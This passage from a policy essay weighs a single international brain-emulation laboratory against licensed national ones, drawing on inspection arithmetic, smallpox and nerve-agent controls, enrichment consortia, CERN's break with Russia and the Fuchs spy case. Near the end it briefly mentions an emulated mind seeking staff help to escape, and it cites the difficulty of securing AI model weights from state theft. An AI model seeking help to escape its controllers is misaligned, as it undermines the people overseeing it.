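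A government that owned a licensed laboratory could order its staff to scan an extra brain or copy an emulation file, using equipment already in place. Under an exclusive right, no government would have a lawful laboratory of its own to misuse, though somebody could still misuse the international one.

Licensed laboratories would also help hide a secret project. If a laboratory with 16,000 fast microscopes ordered 10% more parts than it needed, the surplus would be enough to build 1,600 more microscopes and run a secret scan lasting ten years. Under an exclusive right, no government would have a lawful reason to place such a large order. But ordinary neuroscience could still hide some purchases. If each laboratory that maps mouse brains owned 10 to 20 of the same microscopes, 80 to 160 such laboratories would together own 1,600. The single laboratory would also train staff from many countries,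 most of whom would eventually take their skills home.

Finally, a government with a licence could explain away an unlisted building as a store, a training centre or an annexe that somebody had forgotten to register, and the argument could last for months while the work continued. A government with no right to scan human brains would find the building much harder to explain. A strict register could remove some of these excuses by treating every unlisted building as a violation, but officials do forget to register things, and other governments might hesitate to punish a plausible mistake.

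### Counting sites and inspectors

Concentrating the work in one laboratory might make cheating at declared sites easier to detect. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a team of inspectors can fully cover one site and has a 90% chance of catching any diversion there. There are 20 licensed laboratories but only four teams, and a cheater picks a site without knowing where the teams are. The chance that a team is at that site is 4 in 20, so the chance of catching the diversion is 0.2 × 0.9, or 18%. With a single laboratory, a team is always at the site, so the chance is 90%.

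| Declared sites | Chance of catching diversion with four teams | Teams needed to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1 |
| 4 | 90% | 4 |
| 10 | 36% | 10 |
| 20 | 18% | 20 |

The difference between 18% and 90% comes entirely from holding the number of inspection teams fixed. Twenty teams would catch 90% of diversion at twenty sites. In this example, using a single laboratory saves money on inspectors, but paying for more inspectors would give the same assurance across many sites. Moving from four fully inspected sites to one would not change the chance of detection.

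The calculation also assumes a single round of inspections. If the four teams moved unpredictably every month and the diversion continued, the chance of catching it would rise to 63% after five months and 86% after ten, assuming each month was an independent draw. Repeated inspection would help detect an unauthorised scan, which takes months or years, but would do little to catch someone copying an emulation file, which could take less than four days.

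Having one emulation laboratory instead of four would save about $225 million a year on inspectors, if each laboratory needed 300 of them, like the enrichment plant of 1946. The three extra laboratories would need 900 more inspectors, at an assumed $250,000 a year each. That is a lot of money for an inspectorate, but the microscopes for one human scan would cost $3 billion to $4 billion.

Twenty laboratories would need 6,000 inspectors, and fewer than 5,000 people in the world now work on anything close to emulation. Many inspectors would only check doors and deliveries, which takes no neuroscience, but the teams might still run out of experts before they ran out of money. In that case, having fewer sites would give assurance that more spending could not buy, at least until the agency had trained more people. At present prices, though, nobody is likely to build twenty human-scale laboratories.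 A more realistic choice is between one and perhaps three or four, which would make the staffing problem much milder.

### Cheaters can choose the easier route

A government that wants a human emulation could cheat at a declared site or build a secret site. If it chooses the route less likely to be detected, the treaty's assurance equals the lower of the two chances of detection.

Suppose that inspectors and intelligence agencies would find a hidden site 40% of the time. With 20 licensed laboratories and four inspection teams, a cheater would choose diversion, which inspectors would catch only 18% of the time. Replacing the 20 laboratories with one would raise the chance of catching diversion to 90%, so the cheater would build a hidden site instead and face a 40% chance of being caught. Better checks at the single laboratory would not raise that chance. Nine teams covering the 20 laboratories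 would achieve the same result, because they would catch just over 40% of diversion.

Moving from four well-inspected laboratories to one would leave assurance at 40%, unless the exclusive right made hidden sites easier to find by removing their cover. If it raised the chance of finding them from 40% to 50%, the treaty would catch 50% of cheating. The case for an exclusive right rather than a good register therefore depends almost entirely on the size of that increase, which nobody has estimated for emulation.

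The 40% is invented too, but Iraq's history makes a low figure plausible. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) recounts that Iraq hid the extent of its nuclear programme from the United States before the 1991 Gulf War. For years afterwards, with United Nations inspectors in the country, it concealed parts of that programme and most of its work on biological weapons. This came to light only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. One case isn't enough to estimate a percentage, and a hall of 16,000 microscopes would be harder to hide than a biological weapons laboratory. But by the late 2040s 64 microscopes might be enough, and a hall of that size would be no harder to hide than the laboratory.

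Taking the lower of the two chances also wrongly assumes that both routes are equally cheap and useful to the cheater. Building a hidden scanning plant would cost billions, while bribing a technician might cost very little, so some cheaters would try diversion even if it were riskier. Good checks at the declared laboratory would force them to spend more and wait longer. These checks would matter most against someone who wanted a copy of an existing emulation but could never afford to scan a brain. A thief would have to get the file past the inspectors and then run it somewhere unnoticed. If the checks caught 90% of thefts and investigators found only 5% of hidden computers, about one attempt in ten would succeed, and nearly all the protection would come from the checks.

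### Inspections that reveal too much

Raising the chance of finding hidden sites means letting inspectors into more places, which governments tend to resist even when they have no forbidden work to hide. Coe and Vaynman explain why with a model of two rival states. One of them could secretly invest in weapons, and the other wants to prevent it by offering a deal. In each period, investing costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. Monitoring detects the attempt with probability *τ*. In slightly simplified notation, the first state will keep to the deal only if

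*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*.

Here *S* is the most the deal can offer the state beyond what it would get if the deal collapsed, and *G* is how much better off the state would be with the new weapons than under punishment. The factor *δ*, which is below 1, discounts the future. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, because the deal ends if the cheating is detected or succeeds. The model assumes that everyone learns of a success at once. The right side is what the cheater can expect to gain. The quicker and more valuable the cheating, the higher *τ* has to be. By this reasoning, stealing an emulation file would need closer monitoring than a ten-year scan.

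Inspectors looking for cheating also learn about the inspected state's weaknesses. Past some level of access, the monitoring state would learn so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own arms than to honour the deal. An agreement is therefore possible only if the inspected state can safely allow enough monitoring to deter cheating. If monitoring revealed only cheating, the two states could always find a level that worked.

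Iraq had no such overlap. Saddam had suspended his weapons programmes by 1996, though he planned to resume them once sanctions ended. He no longer had banned weapons, yet he kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also protected him, and his palaces were large enough to conceal a laboratory. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated the inspection teams. Full access would have reassured the Americans about the weapons, but it would also have shown them how to reach Saddam.

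Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build, usually in an open shipyard where spies could see it. They failed to limit aircraft, because factories that made airliners could switch to bombers, and checking them would have exposed military secrets. Scanning a human brain with present technology is more like building a battleship. Running an emulation is already more like building aircraft, because 20,000 AI chips might be running almost anything, and some of the data centres that inspectors would want to enter belong to armies and intelligence agencies.

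Joint operation would ease this problem at the declared laboratory. Staff from rival countries would work there together, and the site would contain no national weapons programme or company designs for them to discover. Licensed national laboratories could also reduce the risk if governments kept them separate from military and commercial work, but some would probably share buildings or computers with other projects.

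Joint operation would help much less with hidden sites, because inspectors would still have to visit suspicious buildings in countries that didn't want them there. A neutral inspectorate could in principle report only whether it had found a violation. Coe and Vaynman point out that both sides would have to trust it to report honestly and to keep out spies, and the teams in Iraq failed to keep them out. Keeping out spies might be even harder for a laboratory with staff from every member state.

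The 1946 board hoped that much of the inspection would hardly look like inspection, because its agency would have mines, plants and laboratories in many countries, and its staff there would pick up news of what local scientists were doing. An emulation laboratory on one site would lose that advantage even with an exclusive right, because the agency's experts would all be in one place and a hidden laboratory would probably be somewhere else.

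Better inspection methods can also make an agreement possible. In the 1980s American and Soviet negotiators wanted to ban a class of mobile missiles. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and the Americans eventually decided they couldn't accept such inspections either. A later proposal gave inspectors access to one missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Data centre inspectors would similarly need a test that detected a human emulation without revealing anything else about the work on the chips.

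### Drawing the line around ordinary neuroscience

An exclusive right makes cheating easier to detect only if inspectors can recognise the forbidden activity without asking what it is for. The board's task was easier in 1946 because uranium was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction, and rich deposits were rare. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* concedes that control would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could be had from "clay or iron". Emulation has no equivalent of uranium, since human brains are everywhere and the microscopes, chemicals and chips all have other uses.

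Even for uranium, the board proposed only a partial monopoly, because it expected a complete one to irritate people so much that they might stop supporting the plan. It reserved mining, the production of bomb material and research on explosives for the agency, and left medical tracers, small reactors and some power stations to governments and companies. The power stations were to use "denatured" fuel, which the agency would have treated to make it unsuitable for bombs. The board admitted that new methods might make this fuel dangerous and that the line between reserved and permitted work would "not stay fixed".

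A similar limit on scanning seems possible. A treaty might allow only the international laboratory to image more than one cubic centimetre of any human brain in enough detail to show synapses. One cubic centimetre is about a thousand times the largest human sample mapped so far, but less than a thousandth of a brain. The limit would have to apply to each brain rather than each laboratory, or a government could legally divide one brain among 1,200 laboratories. Other laboratories could still study mice and small surgical samples, and make whole-brain X-ray maps too coarse to show synapses. Inspectors would need to check tissue records and microscope settings, but would not have to determine the purpose of the work.

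A wider ban would be easier to enforce. Coe and Vaynman mention that the powers of the 1920s and 1930s could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military, so that nobody had to tell them apart. But people wanted cars and lorries. An emulation treaty could likewise forbid anyone outside the laboratory to map the synapses of any mammal. That would make a secret human project much easier to detect, but it would also end much useful research on mice. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe this as a general dilemma for arms control, since governments want to limit military technology without giving up its civilian uses.

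Running a human emulation is much harder to distinguish from legal work. Researchers have already simulated 86 billion simplified neurons, as many as a human brain has, without a map of anyone's synapses. An inspector would have to find out where the wiring data came from to tell that kind of model from a human emulation. A smaller program trained to imitate an emulation might contain no recognisable wiring. The treaty could make it illegal for anyone else to possess a human emulation file. That would be a clear offence, but inspectors would have to find drives small enough to fit in the back of a car.

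## What happened when other dangerous work was confined to approved sites?

Governments already confine some dangerous work to approved sites. Only two laboratories may keep the smallpox virus, each country may have one main plant for making nerve agents, and groups of governments jointly own some of the plants that enrich uranium. None of these arrangements puts all the world's work of its kind in one place, but they have operated for decades, whereas the atomic agency proposed in 1946 was never created.

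### Smallpox: from 75 laboratories to two

Smallpox killed up to 30% of the people who caught it. The last natural case was in Somalia in 1977. A medical photographer in Birmingham, England, later died in an outbreak linked to a university laboratory that kept the virus. By the time the World Health Organization (WHO) declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, laboratory freezers were the most likely source of a new outbreak.

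*Post-Eradication Operations*, a chapter in WHO's history of the smallpox eradication campaign, reports that 75 laboratories held the virus in 1975, seven in December 1979 and four at the end of 1981. A WHO commission had recommended no more than four. Britain finished a research project in 1982 and sent its stocks to the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC) in Atlanta. South Africa destroyed its stocks in December 1983, which left only the CDC and an institute in Moscow. In 1994 the Russian collection moved to VECTOR, a research centre in Siberia.

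WHO managed this without a treaty. It asked laboratories to destroy their stocks or hand them over, and those that had stopped working with the virus had little reason to refuse. South Africa was more reluctant because it was politically isolated and its health officials feared they would have trouble diagnosing an unexpected case without the virus. They changed their minds when Keith Dumbell, a virologist on WHO's committee, gave them cloned fragments of the virus's DNA, which cannot replicate.

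*Post-Eradication Operations* gives practical reasons for keeping both remaining laboratories. Each had a high-security building and experienced staff, and tested samples from suspected cases around the world. The American and Soviet governments thought this useful enough to keep paying for it. Rivalry probably mattered too, though that is an inference from the Cold War setting. A single repository would have left one superpower without the virus, and it is hard to see why either would have agreed to that. The United States and China might object to a single emulation laboratory for the same reason.

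Since 2007 the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body, has required inspections of both repositories every two years. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* explains that independent experts usually come after staff have shut down and decontaminated the laboratory, so that they can enter areas that are hard to reach when people are handling live virus. WHO (2018) describes a five-day inspection at the CDC in May 2017. Two of the inspectors were allowed into the long-term storage area, and two representatives of the Russian repository attended as observers. The team examined the inventory and watched a recording of staff moving material, but saw no practical work because the laboratory was closed. One of its complaints was that trainers had not signed the training records.

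Inspections have fallen behind schedule. WHO lists no visit to VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, and none to the CDC between May 2019 and May 2022. The covid-19 pandemic probably explains much of the delay. Inspectors last visited VECTOR in November 2025 and the CDC in April and May 2026. WHO (2026) reports that they found nothing at the CDC that needed immediate correction, but identified some areas to strengthen and asked for a plan. UN News' *Safety procedures at Russian smallpox lab satisfy UN health agency* reported that a WHO team, after an earlier visit to VECTOR, concluded that people could work there safely if they strictly applied the existing protocols.

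These visits mainly check safety and would be a poor model for catching diversion. Inspectors can easily examine the air filters during a week when nobody is working, but they are unlikely to catch an unapproved experiment then. At an emulation laboratory, they would need to be present while the laboratory was running.

### The stocks that nobody had counted

On 1 July 2014, US government employees preparing to move a laboratory found vials labelled "variola", the name of the smallpox virus. The vials were in a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus in Bethesda, Maryland, according to Worthy News' *Vials of smallpox virus found where they shouldn’t have been*. The Scientist's *Smallpox Vials Found in FDA Storage* reports that the laboratory belonged to the Food and Drug Administration and that the vials dated from the 1950s. The CDC confirmed that they contained smallpox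 and later grew live virus from two of them.

The United States had no apparent motive for hiding these vials, because it already lawfully held several hundred samples in Atlanta and had taken in stocks from Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. Its officials didn't know what was in one of their own storerooms, three decades after the number of declared holders had fallen to two. The Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999) had noted that destroying the known stocks would give no absolute guarantee that others didn't exist.

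Some laboratories had also held smallpox under another name. Researchers in the Netherlands and Moscow had isolated what they called "whitepox" viruses, and virologists argued for some years about what these were. DNA studies eventually showed that they were identical to smallpox and had probably contaminated the samples.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet biological weapons programme, made a more serious allegation after he moved to the United States in 1992. He said the Soviet Union had gone on producing smallpox as a weapon in the 1980s. If he was right, one of the two approved holders of the virus was running a large secret programme at other sites, and WHO's visits to the Moscow repository did not expose it. That would be the clearest example so far of how little outsiders can learn about undeclared sites from good order at a declared one.

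WHO was better at investigating rumours of smallpox. Between 1980 and 1986 its headquarters received 131 reports of suspected cases, and every one was a false alarm, most often chickenpox or a mistake by journalists. About 70% were resolved within two months. Investigators could settle many of them by examining a scab under an electron microscope. A rumour that somebody was running a human emulation in an army data centre would be much harder to settle.

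### A temporary arrangement

WHO's advisers recommended destroying the remaining smallpox virus in 1986, and again in 1990 and 1994. In 1996 the World Health Assembly set June 1999 as the date for destruction. In 1999 the committee was split. Five of its nine members wanted immediate destruction, two wanted to wait for a review in five years, and two wanted to keep the virus indefinitely. WHO's *Smallpox* still describes the arrangement as "temporary retention". According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the Assembly again endorsed keeping the virus in 2024 and plans another review by 2029.

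Part of the reason is that the research turned out not to be finished. In 1986 the committee thought that no remaining work justified keeping live virus. By the mid-1990s American advisers wanted to test drugs and vaccines in case somebody used an undeclared stock as a weapon, so the fear of hidden stocks became an argument for keeping the declared ones. WHO's *Progress reports* (2025) show both repositories still proposing new studies. The committee was also recommending further work on antiviral drugs, partly because smallpox research had helped with outbreaks of mpox, a related disease. An emulation laboratory could easily end up in the same position. If its members suspected that a rival had a hidden emulation, they would want to keep their own files to study what such an emulation could do.

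### One main plant per country for nerve agents

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons but lets governments make small amounts of the most dangerous agents, such as sarin and VX, for research, medicine and protection. These agents are on a list called Schedule 1. A country may never have more than one tonne of them in total, or acquire more than one tonne in a year. The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires a country that makes them to do so at a "single small-scale facility", apart from the exceptions below. No reaction vessel there may hold more than 100 litres, and the vessels larger than five litres may hold no more than 500 litres combined. The equipment must also be unable to run continuously.

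The "single" facility is only the largest of several kinds:

| Type of site | Number per country | Annual limit at each site |
|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | One | 1 tonne, counted across the whole country |
| Other site for protective work | One | 10 kg |
| Other medical or research sites | No fixed number | 10 kg |
| Small medical or research laboratories | No fixed number | Under 100 g, with no declaration or inspection |

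About ten milligrams of VX on the skin can kill an adult, so the 100 grams allowed by the last exemption is on the order of ten thousand lethal doses. The exemption makes sense in a treaty meant to prevent chemical warfare, because an army would want tonnes, but a limit that high offers little protection against assassins.

Governments must send the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) a description of a new facility, with diagrams and a list of equipment, at least 180 days before it opens. Inspectors then visit and may install monitoring instruments. At the single small-scale facility, which is the main plant, their stated aim is to check that the government has declared its quantities correctly and stayed under a tonne. At the other declared sites, they must also check that the amounts fit the declared purpose and that nobody has diverted the chemical. The test at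 the main plant is therefore simpler and based on things inspectors can measure. A limit on microscopes would give emulation inspectors a similar test.

The annex doesn't explain why negotiators settled on one such plant per country rather than one for the whole world. The most likely reason is that an army that fears a gas attack wants to test its masks and antidotes against the real agent, and would not want a foreign body to learn which agents get through. A single world plant would also have had to ship nerve agents to every government that wanted to run these tests. The treaty allows transfers between members, but only with 30 days' notice, and the recipient may not pass the chemicals to a third country.

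It is less clear that governments would need their own human emulations for defence. They might want experts who could recognise a hidden emulation, but those experts could train at an international laboratory. But if emulations proved useful for military planning or code-breaking, defence ministries would probably make the same argument for national sites that they could make for nerve agents.

### Paperwork and poison

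Under a closed register, any work at an unlisted site is a violation, but in practice the OPCW treats some omissions as reporting errors. According to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), if inspectors at a declared plant discover that it worked with a newly listed chemical the previous year and the government did not report it, they record an "issue requiring further attention". They then ask for a corrected declaration and keep the file open until it arrives. The OPCW has a separate procedure for governments that come forward about a plant they failed to declare.

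This leniency is sensible, since governments would report fewer of their mistakes if every report led to an accusation. But it also lets a government that is about to be caught cheating pass off the violation as an oversight. An emulation register would need a similar procedure for honest mistakes, and it would be hard to write one that dishonest governments couldn't abuse.

The list of chemicals also has to be updated as new ones are developed. In March 2018 somebody tried to kill Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that was not then on Schedule 1. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding some Novichoks to the list, and Russia made proposals of its own. The members approved the changes in November 2019, and they took effect in June 2020, more than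 two years after the attack. Using a Novichok to poison someone was already illegal, because the convention bans any toxic chemical used as a weapon. The list determines which substances a government has to declare at this strictest level.

Russia had finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in September 2017, a little over five months before the Salisbury attack. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and gave up a declared stockpile, but the OPCW never accepted that the declaration was complete. International efforts to get rid of what remained were still under way in September 2026, according to the Pandora Report (2026). As with smallpox, the trouble came from things nobody had listed. The limits on declared plants still served their purpose, which was to make large-scale production at those plants difficult.

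### Shared ownership of enrichment plants

Uranium enrichment is the closest of the three cases to a jointly owned laboratory. The centrifuges that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs, so people have often suggested that several countries should jointly own each plant. In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), asked a group of experts to study the idea. Bruno Pellaud, a former head of the agency's inspectors, chaired the group, and its report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, appeared in 2005.

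The experts thought that shared ownership would add some assurance. Staff from several countries would watch one another, and the host country would find it harder to use the plant for bomb-making while foreign partners worked there. If joint plants replaced national ones, there would be fewer sites to protect. But the experts recognised that joint projects could spread sensitive knowledge, and an engineer had taken centrifuge designs from a European joint programme to Pakistan in the 1970s. They saw joint ownership as a supplement to IAEA inspection, not a substitute, and did not estimate how much assurance it would add.

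Their two main examples were Urenco and Eurodif. Urenco, which Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany set up under a 1970 treaty, built plants in all three countries. Eurodif had a single large plant in France, with investors from Belgium, Italy, Spain and Iran, but only France had access to the technology. Both companies supplied fuel for decades. Eurodif is the more cautious model, because most of its partners were in effect customers who held shares. They could see the accounts and were entitled to some of the fuel, but they were poorly placed to notice misuse of the machines. An emulation laboratory run like Eurodif would protect its methods better but give its members much less reason to trust the host.

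Few other joint plants followed. Governments had studied similar proposals in the 1970s and 1980s, and the experts concluded that these had failed mainly because countries could not agree on what commitments members should make. Countries also had less reason to join such plants because they could usually buy enriched uranium on the market. Many governments without enrichment plants suspected that countries with them wanted to keep a cartel. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty they had a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and a rule that only multinational plants could enrich uranium would have restricted that right. The experts thought that countries were unlikely to accept such a rule soon, and that they would accept it only if it applied to every country, including those with nuclear weapons.

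Later projects mostly offered fuel instead of shared control. The IAEA opened a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan in 2019 for countries whose normal supply fails for political reasons. Russia set up an enrichment centre at Angarsk in which other countries can buy shares, but they don't get access to the centrifuge technology. Neither scheme requires a government to give up the right to build its own plant.

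One advantage of an exclusive right over human emulation is that nobody sells human emulations, so there are no companies to close and no governments that depend on their own facilities. But the laboratory would also have nothing to sell. Urenco's owners get fuel and profits, while members of an emulation laboratory might pay for decades before they got anything. They would have to value the assurance that nobody was doing rival work, or the distant hope of a useful emulation.

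### Things that grow, and things that copy

An emulation laboratory would have to guard both its scanning operation, which is like a factory, and the resulting files, which are in some ways more like a virus.

| What is guarded | How somebody could get more | State of the research |
|---|---|---|
| Smallpox virus | Grow it from a tiny sample | Reopened after advisers thought it finished |
| Nerve agents | Make them, in proportion to the equipment | Mostly settled, with occasional new agents |
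| Enriched uranium | Run a large plant | Settled and commercial |
| A human brain scan | Use thousands of microscopes, at present | Nobody has done it |
| An emulation file | Copy it in less than four days | Nobody has made one |

The size limits on chemical plants carry over well to scanning. A treaty could cap the number of fast microscopes at a site, as the convention caps the volume of a plant's vessels. An exemption for small samples would be safer than the convention's exemption for nerve agents, because 100 grams of VX can kill many people, whereas a scan of one cubic centimetre of brain cannot produce an emulation of anyone.

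Such a cap would need regular revision, but ordinary diplomatic delay might not matter much. The changes to Schedule 1 came into force about 18 months after the OPCW evaluated the first proposal. If imaging improves fivefold per decade, it improves by about 27% in 18 months, so a cap of 1,000 microscopes would by then allow as much scanning as 1,270 could have done at the start. A sudden invention that made scanning a hundred times faster would be a much bigger problem, and the members would need a way to tighten the cap in days.

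Limits on quantity would not control emulation files, because a single copy is complete. Smallpox poses the same problem, since a trace of live virus can be grown into any amount, so WHO kept the number of holders very low. It also restricted pieces of the virus. The Institute of Medicine describes a rule that no laboratory except the two repositories may hold DNA covering more than 20% of the smallpox genome at any one time. Laboratories that receive fragments also may not pass them on, which makes it harder for several laboratories to combine theirs into a full genome.

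A limit on how much of any one brain a laboratory may scan would work even better than the equivalent limit for smallpox. Smallpox genomes are much alike, so pieces from different sources might fit together, but a fifth of one person's brain and four-fifths of another's would not make a working emulation of either.

Smallpox has since become easier to obtain without a stored sample. Scientists have published its complete genome, which is about 186,000 letters long and short enough to email. WHO's research committee noted in 2021 that a laboratory in one country had rebuilt the covid-19 virus from its published sequence before that country reported its first case. Smallpox is a much larger virus and would be harder to build, but guarding two collections protects the world less than it did in 1983. An emulation file is far bigger than a genome but needs no biological assembly. An emulation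 laboratory could perhaps publish its methods for preserving tissue or tracing neurons, but it could never publish a person's complete wiring diagram the way scientists published the smallpox genome.

No human emulation file exists yet, so a treaty signed before the first scan would start from a true count of zero, with no forgotten copies to turn up later. WHO, by contrast, started with 75 known holders of smallpox virus and an unknown number of forgotten vials. Emulation's advantage would disappear with the first unauthorised copy, and a treaty signed after several countries had scanned brains would never have it.

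But most of the smallpox laboratories had no further use for the virus when they gave up their stocks, whereas emulation researchers would be at the beginning of their work. Asking them to stop is more like asking countries to give up enrichment, which many refused to do. South Africa's case suggests that it helps to offer a government the benefit it wants without the dangerous thing itself. South Africa wanted to diagnose smallpox, and harmless DNA met that need. Fuel banks work on the same principle. An emulation laboratory might keep the files and share its emulations' answers to members' questions. However, a government could test a DNA fragment or a shipment of fuel for itself, but it might need to run the file to check that an answer came from an untampered emulation.

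## What could the host country or an insider do?

A laboratory has to be in some country and depend on that country's police, courts and power companies. If there were only one emulation laboratory, every lawful human emulation in the world would be within reach of one government and one staff.

### What the host controls

Most simply, the host country could seize the laboratory. Soldiers could take the building in an afternoon, along with the microscopes, files, computers and staff, and no guard that an international body could afford would stop them. In 1946, Lilienthal's board didn't think an atomic agency could defend its plants against the country they stood in. It wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that a United Nations guard would be "little more than a token".

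Most of a host's powers are quieter, such as deciding who may enter the country. When the United States became host to the United Nations, it agreed not to obstruct people whom the organisation invited to its headquarters. In 2025 it refused visas to the Palestinian delegation anyway, which many governments regarded as a breach of the agreement. The General Assembly voted 145 to 5 to let the Palestinians take part remotely, with pre-recorded statements (United Nations, 2025). In 1988, after Washington refused Yasser Arafat a visa, the Assembly moved a debate to Geneva. Those remedies work for speeches, but inspectors need to be on site, and a scanning hall cannot be temporarily moved to another country. A host could therefore weaken inspections by delaying the best inspectors' visas.

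The host could also cut off the electricity. A saved emulation would survive a blackout, though the emulated person would lose everything since the last save. But a long power cut could spoil brain tissue during the days of chemical treatment, and nobody could replace it. Generators would cover a few days but probably not a dispute that lasted for months.

A security agency could order an employee to hand over a password and forbid them to tell anyone. An employee who was a citizen of the host country and had a family there would find it hard to refuse.

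The host would also have the best opportunities to spy. Its companies would lay the cables, deliver the drives and clean the offices. The laboratory might even need help from the host's security service. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that without government help it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing an AI model's weights. Stealing weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, is much like stealing an emulation file. The host's security service could follow suspects and watch for foreign agents, but to protect the files it would have to learn how the laboratory guarded them, and it could use that knowledge to steal them.

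A host country that wanted an emulation would probably copy the file and let the laboratory carry on as before. Perhaps nobody would notice, unlike if it seized the laboratory, which everyone would see.

### The 1946 argument for several sites

Lilienthal's board wanted one owner for dangerous atomic work, but not one site. In 1946 the important plants and laboratories were all in the United States. The board pointed out that other countries' only protection against these was America's peaceful intentions or secret bomb projects of their own. Giving the plants to an international agency would not have changed that if they had stayed in Tennessee and Washington State.

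The board therefore wanted the agency's charter to include a plan to spread plants and stockpiles among countries to keep a "strategic balance". If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would still have similar plants on theirs, so the seizure "need not place them at a disadvantage". Security would take priority over economics in deciding which countries got a plant. A country that got one would choose where to put it and could use the electricity it produced.

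The classic argument for a single owner was thus also an argument against a single site, so people who cite it in favour of one emulation laboratory can use it only to support single ownership.

The board had other ways of buying time. The agency would keep its stockpiles small and, where possible, in a form unsuitable for bombs. With these precautions, the board expected that a country would need a year or more after a seizure to make enough weapons to matter in a war. The warning from an emulation laboratory would depend on how far the work had got:

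| What the host seizes | Time before it could use it |
|---|---|
| Atomic plants under the 1946 plan | A year or more |
| A hall of 16,000 fast microscopes, before any scan | About a year, plus tracing |
| The same hall, nine months into a one-year scan | About three months, plus tracing |
| An emulation file and the computers that run it | None |

One emulation would not decide a war, so the last row is less alarming than it looks. If each copy needed 20,000 H100s, as the 2026 memo estimates, a host with a tenth of the world's forecast stock could run 200 copies. Even at five times human speed, 200 copies of one person might not be worth much to an army, depending on who the person was and whether they cooperated. But their captors could repeatedly restart them from the same saved state, trying different threats and lies each time. This is a reason to put the laboratory in a country with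 few AI chips, although the host could give the file to an ally that had plenty.

Copying the 1946 balance would require a site in each major power, with its own files and computers. A country that seized its site would then not leave the others behind, but thieves would have more places to steal a file from.

### When the members fall out

CERN's relationship with Russia shows how quickly politics can change who belongs to an international laboratory. CERN's cooperation with the Soviet Union dates from a 1967 agreement, and the relationship outlasted the Cold War. Two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, CERN suspended Russia's observer status. In December 2023 the CERN Council decided to let its cooperation agreements expire, with Belarus on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November 2024 (CERN, 2023).

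Both agreements ended as planned, according to Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine, CERN ceases cooperation with Russia* (2024). About 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes had worked at CERN before the invasion. Many had lived near Geneva for years, and without a link to CERN they would lose their visas. About 90 found posts with European or American institutes and could stay. CERN and its partners had to replace 2.3 million Swiss francs a year in running costs and promised equipment worth 50 million francs. Russia's foreign ministry called the decision "politically motivated and absolutely unacceptable", according to World Nuclear News' *CERN's decision to end cooperation with Russian scientists criticised by Moscow* (2024).

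Russia had never been a full member, so CERN only had to let a five-year agreement expire. Expelling a full member from an emulation laboratory would probably be harder. CERN's break with Russia was also incomplete. According to *Support to MPAs who are affiliated to JINR*, the council kept its agreement with the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow. The institute is formally international, but nearly 80% of its budget comes from Russia. Existing joint work continues, but no new projects can start.

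However, particle physics has few military secrets. If the members of an emulation laboratory fell out, they would have a much stronger reason to expel a rival country, because that country's staff could reach the files. The expelled staff would go home knowing how to scan a brain, and their country would have little reason to keep respecting a monopoly that excluded it. Sasha Glazov, a physicist in Hamburg who comes from Dubna, told Physics Today that young Russian physicists cut off from CERN might turn to work that supports Russia's military aims.

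### Klaus Fuchs

Klaus Fuchs was a German physicist and communist who fled to Britain in 1933. He became a British citizen in 1942 and worked on Britain's atomic bomb research while passing its secrets to Soviet intelligence. In late 1943 Britain sent him to New York with a team of scientists joining the Manhattan Project. He moved to Los Alamos in August 1944 and worked on implosion, the Nagasaki bomb's method of squeezing plutonium with explosives, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Klaus Fuchs*. The London Review of Books' *Klaus Fuchs* quotes his own list of what he gave a Soviet agent at one meeting near Los Alamos. The list included how to detonate the bomb, the outer size of its explosive charge and much of what anyone then knew about implosion.

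The Americans had not investigated Fuchs. According to an FBI file on the case, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, accepted Britain's assurance that its security service had cleared the whole team. The army never asked the FBI to investigate any of them. When Fuchs visited again in 1947, a British official wrote on 22 October to request access for him, and the US Atomic Energy Commission granted it by letter on 7 November. The commission's general manager later said it accepted British and Canadian clearances "just as they accept ours". By September 1949 the FBI knew that Fuchs's name was on a captured German list of communists and Soviet agents, and that his brother-in-law in Massachusetts had belonged to the Communist Party.

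An American investigation might still have missed Fuchs. MI5's *Klaus Fuchs* recounts that the British security service reviewed his record after the war, including old allegations of communism, and found nothing incriminating. Investigators identified him in 1949 only because American codebreakers had read Soviet messages. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that year, and some experts think his spying brought the test forward by one or two years.

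Fuchs said he believed the Soviet Union had a right to know about the bomb. Some staff at an emulation laboratory might similarly think that no group of governments should keep such knowledge to itself. They might also have a motive that atomic spies never had, because an emulated person could ask them for help escaping.

### A. Q. Khan

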